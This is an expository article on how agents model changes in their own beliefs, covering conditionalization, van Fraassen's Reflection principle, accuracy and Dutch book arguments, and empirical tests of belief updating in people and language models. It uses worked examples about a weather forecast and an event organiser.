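# How an agent can model changes in its own beliefs: dynamic consistency and self-prediction in decision theory

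## Probabilities, updating and decisions over time

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what will result from its choices. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. In the textbook case, an agent with beliefs of various strengths and preferences among outcomes makes a single choice. Most important choices, though, extend over time. A patient who agrees to a test today will choose a treatment once the result is in, so today's decision depends partly on a guess about what the patient will then believe and do. That guess is a belief about oneself, and it raises problems that beliefs about external events do not.

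Philosophers, statisticians and economists have worked on these problems, mostly with the same few tools. These tools go back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who in the 1920s and 1930s treated probability as a measure of how strongly a person believes something.

### Probability as degree of belief

A probability in this sense, which philosophers also call a "credence", is a number from 0 to 1. An agent gives 1 to a proposition it is certain is true and 0 to one it is certain is false. A credence differs from a physical chance, such as the chance that a carbon-14 atom will decay within 20 years, but someone who knows the chance will normally adopt it as their credence.

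Bets make a probability more concrete. Roughly, someone whose probability for rain is 0.4 will pay up to $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* notes, a person who hates the anxiety of gambling may be very confident of something and still refuse to bet on it.

Most writers in this tradition are Bayesians, who hold that a rational agent's probabilities must follow certain rules. If exactly one of a list of possibilities is true, none may have a negative probability, and their probabilities must sum to 1. The probability of any proposition is then the sum of the probabilities of the possibilities in which it is true. Many different starting probabilities satisfy these rules, and Bayesians disagree about how many further constraints a rational agent must meet. That dispute matters little here, because the question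 is how an agent's probabilities at one time should relate to its probabilities at another.

### A forecast, and how to respond to it

Suppose an organiser is planning an event for tomorrow afternoon. Today she gives rain a probability of 0.4. Tomorrow morning a forecaster will announce either "wet" or "dry", and she gives each announcement a probability of 0.5. Her probability today for rain is 0.6 conditional on "wet" and 0.2 conditional on "dry". *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) uses the same numbers for a pair of events without describing a scenario.

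The numbers above determine the probability of each of the four possibilities. For instance, the probability of "wet" followed by rain is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

| Possibility | Today | After "wet" | After "dry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wet", and it rains | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "Wet", and no rain | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| "Dry", and it rains | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| "Dry", and no rain | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

Rain has 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 today, as it should. The numbers 0.6 and 0.2 are conditional probabilities. The probability of A given E is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of E:

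P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is not zero.

The conditional probability of rain given "wet" is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The organiser has this probability today, before any announcement. It is how likely she now thinks rain is, supposing that the announcement is "wet".

Conditionalization is the rule that turns such suppositions into new beliefs. When an agent learns E and nothing more, its new probability for A should equal its old probability for A given E. In the table, when the organiser hears "wet", she sets both "dry" possibilities to zero and doubles the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Rain with "wet" remains one and a half times as probable as no rain with "wet". The usual defence of keeping this ratio is that "wet" is true in both possibilities, so hearing it gives her no reason to favour either.

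The rule requires the possible things the agent could learn to form a partition, meaning that they exclude one another and cover every case, as "wet" and "dry" do. E must also be everything the agent learns. If the forecaster announces "wet" while visibly guessing, the organiser has learned more than "wet", and 0.6 may be the wrong number.

Often an agent knows how reliable a source is and has to work out the conditional probability from that. The table implies that this forecaster announces "wet" with probability 0.75 if rain is coming and one third if it is not. Bayes' theorem runs the calculation backwards:

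P(rain given "wet") = P("wet" given rain) × P(rain) / P("wet") = 0.75 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.6.

Bayes' theorem is arithmetic about one set of probabilities at one time. Arithmetic cannot establish conditionalization, because conditionalization is a norm for how an agent's probabilities should change between two times. *Conditionalization*, an entry written for the Blackwell Companion to Epistemology, rightly stresses this difference.

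Even as a norm, conditionalization can be read in two ways. It may require the agent to change its beliefs by the rule when the evidence arrives, or it may require that any plan the agent now has for changing its beliefs follow the rule. The main arguments for conditionalization support only the norm about plans. An agent can satisfy that norm and still end up with beliefs other than the ones it planned to have, so an agent predicting its own beliefs has to consider whether it will follow its plan.

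### Expected utility and decision trees

The organiser can hold the event outdoors, which is worth 10 to her if it stays dry and −10 if it rains, or indoors, which is worth 3 either way. These numbers are utilities, which measure how much she prefers one outcome to another. Their zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the relative sizes of the differences between them are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains utilities through lotteries, an idea from Ramsey and later from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The value of indoors depends on what gamble between the best outcome and the worst she would accept in exchange for it. A value of 3 means she is indifferent between a certain indoor event and an outdoor one with a 0.35 probability of rain, since 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 10 = 3.

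The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. Orthodox decision theory tells an agent to choose the option with the highest expected utility. If the organiser had to decide today, going outdoors would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so she should book the hall. More generally, she should go outdoors when her probability of rain is below 0.35 and indoors when it is above.

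If she can wait for the forecast, she faces a sequence of events, which a decision tree lays out from left to right. The tree branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. Hers begins with a chance event, the forecast ("wet" or "dry"). Each forecast leads to a choice between outdoors and indoors, and choosing outdoors leads to a final chance event, rain or no rain. A plan specifies a choice for each forecast, so she has four possible plans.

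| Plan | Value if "wet" | Value if "dry" | Expected utility today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors whatever the forecast | −2 | 6 | 2 |
| Indoors whatever the forecast | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Outdoors only after "dry" | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Outdoors only after "wet" | −2 | 3 | 0.5 |

The best plan beats booking the hall immediately by 1.5, so the forecast is worth that much to her. But she gets 4.5 only if she follows the plan tomorrow. With the beliefs in the first table, she will, because her probability of rain will be 0.6 after "wet", above the 0.35 threshold, and 0.2 after "dry", below it. Economists call this agreement between her plan and her later choices dynamic consistency.

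The agreement depends on tomorrow's beliefs. Suppose a second organiser has the same utilities and probabilities today, but knows that she worries about bad weather. She foresees that tomorrow she will overestimate the chance of rain, giving it 0.9 after "wet" and 0.5 after "dry", although she thinks today that the right probabilities would be 0.6 and 0.2. Both of tomorrow's probabilities are above 0.35, so she will move the event indoors whatever the forecaster announces. She therefore judges today that the forecast has no value to her, because waiting for it yields 3, no more than booking the hall now.

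### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Describing what the second organiser foresees requires assigning probabilities to propositions such as "tomorrow I will give rain a probability of 0.9". This requires no new kind of mathematics. Zollman and Dorst have each possibility specify both the facts about the world and what the agent believes. A proposition about the agent's beliefs is then a set of possibilities, like any other proposition.

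For the first organiser, "tomorrow I will give rain 0.6" is true in exactly the two possibilities where the forecaster announces "wet", so it has probability 0.5. For the second organiser, "tomorrow I will give rain 0.9" is true in the same two possibilities, so it also has probability 0.5. Rain has 0.3 of that 0.5, so her probability for rain today, conditional on her giving it 0.9 tomorrow, is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

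An agent can also be unsure what kind of person it will be. Suppose that a third organiser gives probability 0.8 to staying calm tomorrow and 0.2 to overestimating like the second, independently of the weather and the forecast, so that there are now eight possibilities instead of four. Her probability that she will give rain 0.6 tomorrow is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and her probability that she will give it 0.2 is the same. For 0.9 and 0.5, it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 each. The average of the probabilities she might give rain tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is, is 0.46, compared with 0.4 for the calm organiser and 0.7 for the one who is sure to overestimate.

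Some writers have worried that such probabilities lead to an infinite regress of probabilities about probabilities. *Higher Order Probabilities* answers that one can always replace them with a single joint distribution, which assigns probabilities to combinations of facts, as with the eight possibilities. Spohn (2023) avoids the regress with a notation in which the later probabilities an agent thinks about cover only "worldly" matters such as rain, while the agent's actual probabilities also cover its own possible states of belief. This is enough for most purposes, but it works less well when an agent has to reason about what it will later think of its own thinking.

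All three organisers know what they believe today. This assumption, called introspection, is substantial, and some of the hardest disputes in the field depend on dropping it.

### Four ways for beliefs to change

The forecast is the simplest kind of change because the organiser can list in advance what she might learn, and for each item she already has the conditional probability that should become her new belief. A glance at a dark sky, by contrast, may make her more confident of rain without making her certain of anything she could put into words. She then can't use conditionalization in its standard form, which requires her to have become certain of some proposition.

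Beliefs also change through thought alone. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entailed a known irregularity in the orbit of Mercury, and he became more confident of the theory. The data were at least fifty years old, so the calculation gave him no new observation. On the usual reading of conditionalization, an agent's beliefs should change only when it gets new evidence, yet Einstein's change seems reasonable.

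Beliefs can also change through impairment, as when people forget, drink, tire or give in to prejudice. Spohn distinguishes irrational changes, such as falling under the influence of a prejudice that one knows to be irrelevant, from arational ones such as fatigue, which break no rule of reasoning because they are not reasoning. Conditionalization cannot represent forgetting, since a proposition that once has probability 1 keeps it through every later update. The second organiser's overestimate counts as impairment, at least as she sees it today.

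Finally, an agent may conceive of a possibility it had never considered. *How Should Your Beliefs Change When Your Awareness Grows* gives the example of someone who wonders about the politics of a friend, Jan, and sorts people into liberals, centrists and conservatives. If they learn that Jan is not a conservative, they can update in the ordinary way, by ruling out that possibility and rescaling the probabilities of the others. But if they then come across the idea of a libertarian for the first time, they have no earlier probability for "Jan is a libertarian", conditional or otherwise, so they cannot get one by conditionalizing.

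The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed that the probabilities of the old possibilities should at least keep their ratios. If "liberal" and "centrist" each had probability 0.5 and the new possibility gets 0.2, they each fall to 0.4. Katie Steele, Orri Stefánsson and Anna Mahtani have criticised the proposal. It might go wrong if the new concept changes how the agent interprets remarks of Jan's that used to sound liberal, because "liberal" should then lose more probability than "centrist". *How Should Your Beliefs Change When Your Awareness Grows* argues that rationality constrains the response to a new idea much less than it constrains the response to new evidence.

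An agent trying to predict its own future beliefs cannot list those it might form about things it has not thought of. It can, however, suspect that it is missing something and give that suspicion some weight, perhaps based on how often new possibilities have surprised it before. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) applies the same idea to decision trees, where the agent works with a truncated tree and assigns a subjective value to whatever lies beyond the cut.

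### Two questions about predicting oneself

It seems easy to say how the first organiser's present beliefs should relate to the beliefs she expects to have, since the average of her possible probabilities tomorrow, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, equals her probability today. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed such agreement as a general requirement, the Reflection principle. The second organiser violates it, and she seems right to, since expecting a gloomy mood tomorrow is hardly a good reason to raise her probability for rain to 0.7 today. Van Fraassen (1995) remarked that most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would not function properly once he heard the sirens. The difficulty is to say when an agent should defer to its later self, and what it should do otherwise.

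The other question is whether an agent can predict itself without circular reasoning. So far the organiser's beliefs have affected only her choice. Suppose now that her crew can tell what she expects, and that they will bring a large tent only if she expects to be outdoors whatever the forecast. The tent raises the value of an outdoor event in the rain from −10 to 6. If she expects to go outdoors even after a "wet" forecast, the crew brings the tent, so outdoors is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6 against 3 for the hall, and she goes outdoors. If she expects to move indoors after "wet", there is no tent, so outdoors is worth −2 and she moves indoors. Either prediction is correct if she makes it, and the weather, the forecaster's record and her own preferences do not determine which one she should make.

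## Expected future probability and the Reflection principle

If the calm organiser supposes that she will give rain a probability of 0.6 tomorrow, she gives it 0.6 now. Her actual probability today, 0.4, is also the average of the probabilities she might have tomorrow. Philosophers have turned each of these facts into a general requirement, and they call both the "Reflection principle".

### The conditional form and the expectation form

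Let P₀ be an agent's probabilities today and P₁ its probabilities at some later time. The conditional form is the one van Fraassen proposed in 1984:

P₀(A given that P₁(A) = x) = x, provided that P₀(P₁(A) = x) is not zero.

The expectation form says that today's probability equals the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is today:

P₀(A) = the sum, over every possible x, of x × P₀(P₁(A) = x).

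Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected future value, given what is known now, equals its current value. A gambler's wealth is a martingale if every bet is fair, because each bet then leaves it unchanged on average. The expectation form is therefore also commonly called the martingale property.

The expectation form is the older of the two. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023), Spohn traces it to his own 1978 work, where he called it the iteration principle, and to a 1983 paper by the statistician Michael Goldstein. Van Fraassen later wrote that he had not known of Goldstein's argument when he published his own. An earlier version of the idea concerns plain belief instead of probability. In 1968, while working on the surprise examination paradox, Robert Binkley held that someone who believes they will believe something tomorrow should believe it already.

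The conditional form entails the expectation form. The current probability of A, P₀(A), is always the sum, over the possible values x, of P₀(P₁(A) = x) × P₀(A given that P₁(A) = x). The conditional form lets us replace the last factor with x, which makes the sum the expected value of P₁(A).

The reverse does not hold in general. Suppose an organiser overreacts to forecasts and will give rain a probability of 0.7 after "wet" and 0.1 after "dry". The average is still 0.4, her probability today, so she satisfies the expectation form for rain. But today her probability for rain given a "wet" forecast is only 0.6, so her probability for rain given that she will assign it 0.7 tomorrow is also 0.6, rather than 0.7. Her two errors cancel in the average, but not if the expectation form must also hold for propositions about her own beliefs, such as "it will rain, and tomorrow I will give rain 0.7".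 Today she gives this proposition a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Tomorrow, if she knows her own probabilities, she will give it 0.7 after "wet" and 0 after "dry", which averages 0.35. Spohn notes that the two forms become equivalent if they are extended to such propositions and the agent is assumed always to know its current probabilities.

Van Fraassen offered a looser version of the Reflection principle for the many people who have no exact probability for an event such as rain. It requires their present opinion to lie within the range of opinions they think they may come to have. In his example, a television forecaster announces one evening that there is a 50% chance of rain. Under his own manual for overnight updates, the figure would fall below 20% by morning whatever data came in, so nobody who had read the manual would plan around the evening forecast.

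Haim Gaifman gave the most helpful account of why an agent should defer to its later self, which is that it can treat that self as an expert. An agent treats someone as an expert about A if it would adopt their probability for A on learning what it is. We treat weather services this way because they have data we lack. A later self deserves the same deference if it will know everything the agent knows today and more, but not if it will be drunk or forgetful.

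### From conditionalization to Reflection

An agent who conditionalizes satisfies the expectation form automatically. Suppose it will learn exactly one of E₁, E₂ and so on. Its average later probability for A is then

the sum of P₀(Eᵢ) × P₀(A given Eᵢ) = the sum of P₀(A and Eᵢ) = P₀(A).

The first step follows from the definition of conditional probability, and the second holds because exactly one of the E's must be true. The calm organiser's average of 0.4 is an example of this result. The worried organiser, who expects to overestimate the chance of rain, has an average of 0.7, so she cannot be expecting to conditionalize.

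Van Fraassen used this result against his critics. He pointed out that conditionalization was the standard Bayesian rule, and that nobody had attacked it with the counterexamples they now raised against one of its consequences. His point is fair only if the derivation's several assumptions hold.

One assumption is that the things the agent might learn form a partition, a condition that people easily break. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a prize is behind one of three doors, each with probability 1/3. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens an empty door from the other two. Suppose the contestant conditionalizes on "the prize is not behind door 3" if the host opens door 3, and on "the prize is not behind door 2" if he opens door 2. Either way, her probability for door 1 rises to 1/2. She can foresee this, so she violates even the loosest version of Reflection.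 Her mistake is to use propositions that are both true if the prize is behind door 1, and so do not form a partition. If she instead conditionalizes on which door the host opens, her possible evidence does form a partition, and her probability for door 1 stays at 1/3, provided the host chooses at random when he has a choice.

In general, an agent should update on the fact that it has learned E, which may give it more information than E alone. Matthias Hild developed this idea in 1998. According to Spohn, Hild proved that Reflection is equivalent to a rule he called auto-epistemic conditionalization, and worked out exactly when that rule and ordinary conditionalization give different results.

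The agent must also be able to express today everything it might learn, an assumption that Huttegger (2013) makes explicit in *In Defense of Reflection*. If the agent is about to acquire a new concept, the average in the derivation is undefined.

The derivation also requires the agent to be certain that it will conditionalize. It is not enough that the agent will in fact do so, a gap Jonathan Weisberg drew attention to in 2007. The third organiser is unsure whether she will stay calm, and her expected future probability is 0.46. Even if she does stay calm and conditionalizes perfectly, she violates the expectation form today, because it depends on what she expects to do.

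One can avoid the demand for certainty by applying the principle to planned beliefs. Huttegger separates these from the beliefs an agent predicts it will have. Kenny Easwaran calls the version for planned beliefs "plan reflection", and it holds for anyone who plans to conditionalize, however much they doubt they will stick to the plan. The worried organiser can satisfy it because she plans to give rain a probability of 0.6 or 0.2, and the expected value of those is today's 0.4. She predicts she will give it 0.9 or 0.5, which has a higher expected value, but plan reflection doesn't apply to predictions. Plan reflection is therefore much easier to defend, but it is of little use to an agent that wants to know what it will do.

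Finally, the agent needs introspection. To work out what it will believe after "wet", it has to know its current probability for rain conditional on "wet". Van Fraassen restricts his derivation of the conditional form to agents who are entirely correct about their own current opinions. This is a strong restriction, because people are often unsure how confident they are.

Reflection does not entail conditionalization without further assumptions. Fuchs and Schack (2011), in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence*, describe a physicist who measures the polarization of 4,000 photons and records each result as a zero or a one. He gets about 2,000 of each, and his original probabilities treated the order of the results as irrelevant, so conditionalization requires him to give close to even odds on the next result. He then notices that his record matches the first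 4,000 binary digits of π, and gives probability 0.99 to the next result matching the next digit. This seems sensible, although nothing in his original probabilities supports it. Reflection allows it because the principle concerns what he thought beforehand about his later beliefs, and he had not then considered π. This permissiveness was part of Reflection's appeal for van Fraassen, who doubts that rational people must always conditionalize and wanted to know what constrains them when they don't.

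### What an agent may expect

Reflection allows an agent to predict which way her opinion will probably move, though people often take it to rule this out. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who has won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will settle the matter. She should be 99% sure that her confidence will rise by one percentage point, and 1% sure that it will fall by 99 points. The expected change is zero, which is all that Reflection requires.

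In most cases an agent should expect to move towards what it already thinks is true, as the newspaper reader does. Carlsmith gives an exception, which he credits to Katja Grace. Someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill her, so her probability of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. She therefore has an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising her probability of dying to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing the sign and dropping it to zero. Her beliefs are coherent, even though she thinks she will probably become more worried about dying and will probably survive.

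What Reflection does limit is how large a rise an agent can expect. Suppose its probability for A is 0.1, and let r be the probability that its later belief will be 0.5 or more. Those cases contribute at least 0.5 × r to the average of its possible later beliefs, and the remaining cases contribute at least zero. The average has to be 0.1, so 0.5 × r can be no more than 0.1, and r can be no more than 0.2. An agent reaches this limit if it has a 0.2 chance of moving to exactly 0.5 and a 0.8 chance of falling to zero. In general,

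P₀(P₁(A) is at least t) ≤ P₀(A) / t.

This is Markov's inequality, a standard result about averages. In Carlsmith's version, which is easier to remember, the chance that a belief will grow by a factor of x is at most 1/x. If Reflection holds at every step, the limit applies to the chance of ever reaching the higher value, not only to the chance of being there on a fixed date. The same limit applies to losing confidence. Someone who is 99.99% sure of something must give at most a 1% chance to ever being only 99% sure of it.

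The limit is most useful for catching small probabilities that people state but do not really believe. Carlsmith found one in his own report on the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. He had assigned a probability of 5% to the catastrophe and 65% to the development of the relevant AI systems, which implies a risk of about 8% if the systems are developed. On reflection, he expected to be much more worried than that when faced with such systems, and he decided that 5% had been too low.

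He could instead have resolved the conflict by deciding that his later fear would be excessive. People with a phobia of flying know that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but this gives them no reason to think it more likely now. Reflection can show that an agent's present probability conflicts with the one it expects to have later, but someone still has to judge which is mistaken.

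### The argument from accuracy

The best-known defence of Reflection is a betting argument. Huttegger instead defends it from the idea that beliefs are estimates of the truth. This argument has an advantage over the derivation from conditionalization, because it does not require the agent to list what it might learn. The agent needs only probabilities for what its later belief will be, so the argument also applies when the agent is about to have a conversation or simply to think.

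Let the truth value of A be 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false, and let Y be the agent's later probability for A, which the agent does not yet know. One way to measure the inaccuracy of Y is the squared distance between Y and the truth value. If the worried organiser gives rain 0.9, her inaccuracy is 0.1² = 0.01 if it rains and 0.9² = 0.81 if it stays dry. She thinks today that rain has a probability of 0.6 in the cases where she will say 0.9, so she expects an inaccuracy of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33 in those cases. If she planned to say 0.6 instead, she would expect 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The same calculation for "dry" gives 0.25 for the 0.5 she foresees and 0.16 for a belief of 0.2. Overall she expects an inaccuracy of 0.29, whereas planning to say 0.6 and 0.2 would reduce it to 0.20.

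The result is general. An agent's expected inaccuracy always splits into two parts:

expected (truth value − Y)² = expected (truth value − P₀(A given Y))² + expected (P₀(A given Y) − Y)².

The agent cannot reduce the first part by using the value of Y differently, because that part measures the uncertainty about A that remains once Y is known. The second part is zero exactly when Y equals P₀(A given Y), which is the conditional form of Reflection. For the worried organiser, the second part is 0.3² = 0.09, the difference between 0.29 and 0.20. An agent that expects to violate Reflection therefore expects to be less accurate than it could be. It could improve its expected accuracy without extra information by replacing each foreseen belief with its present probability for A given that belief.

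Huttegger shows that the argument holds for squared distance and, more generally, for a large family of measures known as Bregman distances. A condition called propriety selects this family. It requires that an agent, judging by her own probabilities, not expect any other fixed number to be more accurate than the one she holds. Absolute distance fails this test. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 expects to be 0.48 away from the truth on average, but she would expect to be only 0.4 away if she gave it 1. Anyone who thinks rain more likely than not would likewise expect to do better by becoming certain of it, which makes absolute distance a poor measure of accuracy. Propriety therefore seems a reasonable requirement, at least for an agent that cares only about the truth.

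The argument evaluates tomorrow's beliefs using only today's probabilities, so it shows that the worried organiser should wish tomorrow's beliefs were different but gives her no reason to change today's 0.4. Huttegger accepts this. On his view, an agent that violates Reflection cannot regard the way it will form its later beliefs as fully rational, but the violation does not determine what the agent should do about it. His later chapter *Reflection* (2017) also restricts the principle to cases of genuine learning, and adds another argument for it, from the premise that learning should not make one's decisions worse on average.

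### Do real beliefs move predictably?

Reflection concerns what an agent expects to believe, but an observer usually sees only what the agent later believes. To test the martingale property, researchers collect many belief changes and look for a pattern that the agents could have foreseen. If the agents' starting probabilities are right on average, there should be no such pattern. A pattern may mean that the agents update badly, or that their starting probabilities were wrong about the world, which is compatible with Reflection.

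The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test that compares how much a belief moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability over time. The uncertainty of a belief p is p × (1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. If the martingale property holds, movement and the reduction in uncertainty must be equal on average. When the calm organiser hears the forecast, her belief moves up or down by 0.2, so movement is 0.04. Her uncertainty is 0.24 today and will be 0.24 after "wet" or 0.16 after "dry", an average of 0.20, so the average reduction is also 0.04.

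The test is more informative when it follows a belief until the truth is known. By then all of the initial uncertainty of 0.24 has gone, so total movement should average 0.24. If the organiser overreacts and goes to 0.7 or 0.1, her total movement averages 0.30, because she often has to come back. If she underreacts and goes only to 0.5 or 0.3, it averages 0.22. Excess movement is thus a sign of overreaction, and too little movement is a sign of underreaction. People overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, according to the summary of earlier experiments with drawn cards in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

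Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that ordinary political life produces violations of Reflection too. His example is Nathan, who has no political opinions yet but is about to form some. Nathan gives probability 0.5 to "abortion is wrong" and 0.5 to "guns increase safety", and sees no connection between them. He therefore gives 0.5 to the claim that they are either both true or both false. But he knows that most people end up accepting both or rejecting both. Suppose he gives at least 0.4 to becoming a Republican who is at least 70% confident that both are true, and at least 0.4 to becoming a Democrat who is at least 70% confident that both are false. In either case he will give the combined claim at least 0.7, so his expected future probability for it is at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is higher than the 0.5 he gives it today.

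The obvious reply is that Nathan should not treat the two issues as unrelated, because if one party is generally right, the truth of one of its claims is some evidence for the others. Dorst answers with a more general argument based on covariance, a measure of how far two things go together. If the martingale property held, the covariance Nathan now sees between the two claims would equal the covariance he expects to see between them later plus the covariance between his two later opinions. Dorst takes it as obvious that Nathan expects his later opinions to go together and does not expect the claims to seem less connected later than they do now, in which case the equation cannot hold.

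The second premise seems doubtful for anyone who already sees a connection between the two claims. Suppose Nathan links them only because he is unsure which party to trust. Once he has decided, he may have no further reason to link them, and the covariance will shrink. Dorst's argument is strongest against people who treat political issues as independent while knowing how opinions cluster. There are probably many of them, but Dorst stipulates his numbers for Nathan, so they do not show how common the violation is. Dorst does not conclude that such people are irrational. He thinks the problem can be resolved by allowing for uncertainty about what the rational opinions are, which the standard model excludes.

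Researchers have recently run similar tests on language models, whose stated beliefs are easy to collect in bulk. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had six models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers, while another model scored how confident each step of the reasoning sounded. They then checked whether the starting belief predicted the change. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, higher starting beliefs tended to rise further in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions, so the models' first impressions mostly became entrenched. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions. A slope of 0.103 means that if two starting beliefs differ by 0.5, the gap widens by about 0.05 per step. On forecasting questions, answers tended to be less accurate where the effect was stronger.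 Akke and colleagues found the opposite effect when five newer models chose successive batches of experiments and saw the results. The models' beliefs moved too much, especially after the first batch. The team also corrected an error in the earlier method. If the scorer overstates a starting belief, the next change will look too low, which makes even a rational agent seem to overreact. That error would tend to hide entrenchment, so it does not explain why He and colleagues found it. The two results more likely differ because the tasks did, since the models in the first study had only their own reasoning to respond to and those in the second had noisy new data.

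Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeatedly asked two small models the same multiple-choice question while showing them their earlier answers. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Extra training to make early predictions match later ones removed much of the drift, but more coherent predictions were not always better calibrated. The martingale property does not guarantee calibration, because an agent that never changes its beliefs satisfies it even if those beliefs are poorly calibrated.

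## Sure-loss arguments and knowledge of one's own beliefs

The betting argument for Reflection is older than Huttegger's accuracy argument and leads to a harsher conclusion about the worried organiser. If it is right, her beliefs are incoherent, because a bookmaker who knows no more than she does could offer her a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose her money whatever happens.

The simplest sure-loss arguments concern beliefs at a single time. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, describes Alan, who assigns probability 0.6 to "all whales are mammals" and 0.5 to its negation. He will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if all whales are mammals, and 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if they are not. Exactly one ticket will pay, so he spends 1.10 and gets back 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Ramsey's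 passing remark that anyone who breaks the rules of probability can be made to lose by such bets.

### A sure loss over two days

David Lewis found a similar strategy against people who plan to update by some rule other than conditionalization, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. It works on the worried organiser, who today gives rain 0.6 conditional on "wet" but will give it 0.9 if she hears "wet". The bookmaker makes her two offers today:

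- She sells him, for $0.60, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The sale counts only if the forecaster announces "wet", and otherwise she returns the money.
- She pays him $0.15 for a ticket that pays $0.30 if the announcement is "wet".

Tomorrow, if the announcement is "wet", he offers her an ordinary ticket on rain for $0.90. Each price is fair by her probabilities at the time, so she accepts.

| | "Wet", and it rains | "Wet", and no rain | "Dry" |
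|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the conditional ticket on rain | −$0.40 | +$0.60 | 0 |
| Buys the ticket on "wet" | +$0.15 | +$0.15 | −$0.15 |
| Buys the ticket on rain after "wet" | +$0.10 | −$0.90 | no offer |
| Total | −$0.15 | −$0.15 | −$0.15 |

After "wet" she buys for $0.90 what she sold for $0.60, so she loses $0.30 whether or not it rains. The ticket on "wet" spreads that loss so that she loses the same amount after either announcement. In general, the agent loses the difference between her conditional probability and her planned new probability, multiplied by the probability of the evidence. If she were going to underestimate the chance of rain, the bookmaker would reverse every bet. Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that no strategy of this kind works against someone who conditionalizes.

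### Van Fraassen's version

Van Fraassen's 1984 argument for Reflection uses the same bets, but replaces "wet" with a proposition about the agent's own later beliefs. The organiser's conditional ticket now depends on "tomorrow I will give rain 0.9". This makes no difference in the worried organiser's case, because that proposition is true in exactly the possibilities where the announcement is "wet". But the bets no longer depend on a proposition about evidence, so the argument applies whatever causes her beliefs to change.

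Such bets also guarantee a loss for someone who merely thinks she might overestimate the chance of rain. The uncertain organiser, who gives a probability of 0.2 to losing her calm, thinks there is a 0.1 probability that tomorrow she will give rain a probability of 0.9. She will therefore pay $0.03 for a ticket that pays $0.30 if that happens. If it does, she gains $0.27 on this ticket and loses $0.30 on the two rain tickets. If it doesn't, she loses the $0.03 she paid and neither gains nor loses on the rain tickets. She loses $0.03 either way, even if she stays calm and conditionalizes perfectly.

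Most philosophers nevertheless think it can be reasonable to violate Reflection, especially when someone expects their judgment to be impaired. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs explains why this is also a problem for conditionalization. If sure-loss arguments over time can support a false principle, they are poor evidence for conditionalization, unless the argument for Reflection has a flaw that the argument for conditionalization lacks.

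### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on four assumptions:

1. The agent and the bookmaker can foresee how her beliefs might change, and he will be able to tell when they have.
2. At each time, she accepts any bet that is fair or better by her probabilities at that time.
3. Her willingness to accept bets that lose for sure shows a defect in her beliefs.
4. It shows this even when she accepts the bets at different times.

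The assumption about foresight needs limits, because a bookmaker who knew the future could exploit anyone. In Mahtani's example, someone is 0.5 confident in the morning that a cricket match will be cancelled, then sees dark clouds and is 0.75 confident by lunchtime. A bookmaker who knew this in advance could buy a bet on cancellation from her at 0.50 and sell it back at 0.75, though she has done nothing wrong. The argument must therefore assume that the bookmaker has no evidence she lacks. Zollman and Dorst add that he must not be better at reasoning than she is, if we would not call her limits irrational.

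Given these limits, the worried organiser can be exploited only because she overreacts in a fixed way and knows how she will overreact. Someone who hears "wet" and settles on 0.9 without any prior plan also fails to conditionalize, but nobody could have prepared a strategy against her. Lewis's argument therefore supports conditionalization only as a norm about plans.

It also requires the possible evidence to form a partition. J. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that without a partition, people who conditionalize can also lose for sure. For example, a Monty Hall contestant who conditionalizes on the wrong propositions will sell a $1 ticket on door 1 for about $0.33 and buy it back for $0.50, whichever door the host opens.

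Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, disputes the assumption that the worried organiser accepts the bets. Today's tickets look fair to her if she considers them alone, but she knows that if she takes them she will also buy the rain ticket after "wet" and lose $0.15 overall. Refusing costs her nothing, so she refuses if she looks ahead. Maher compares her to someone who gives rain a probability of 0.5 but declines an even bet on it because he would owe tax on his winnings and could not deduct his losses.

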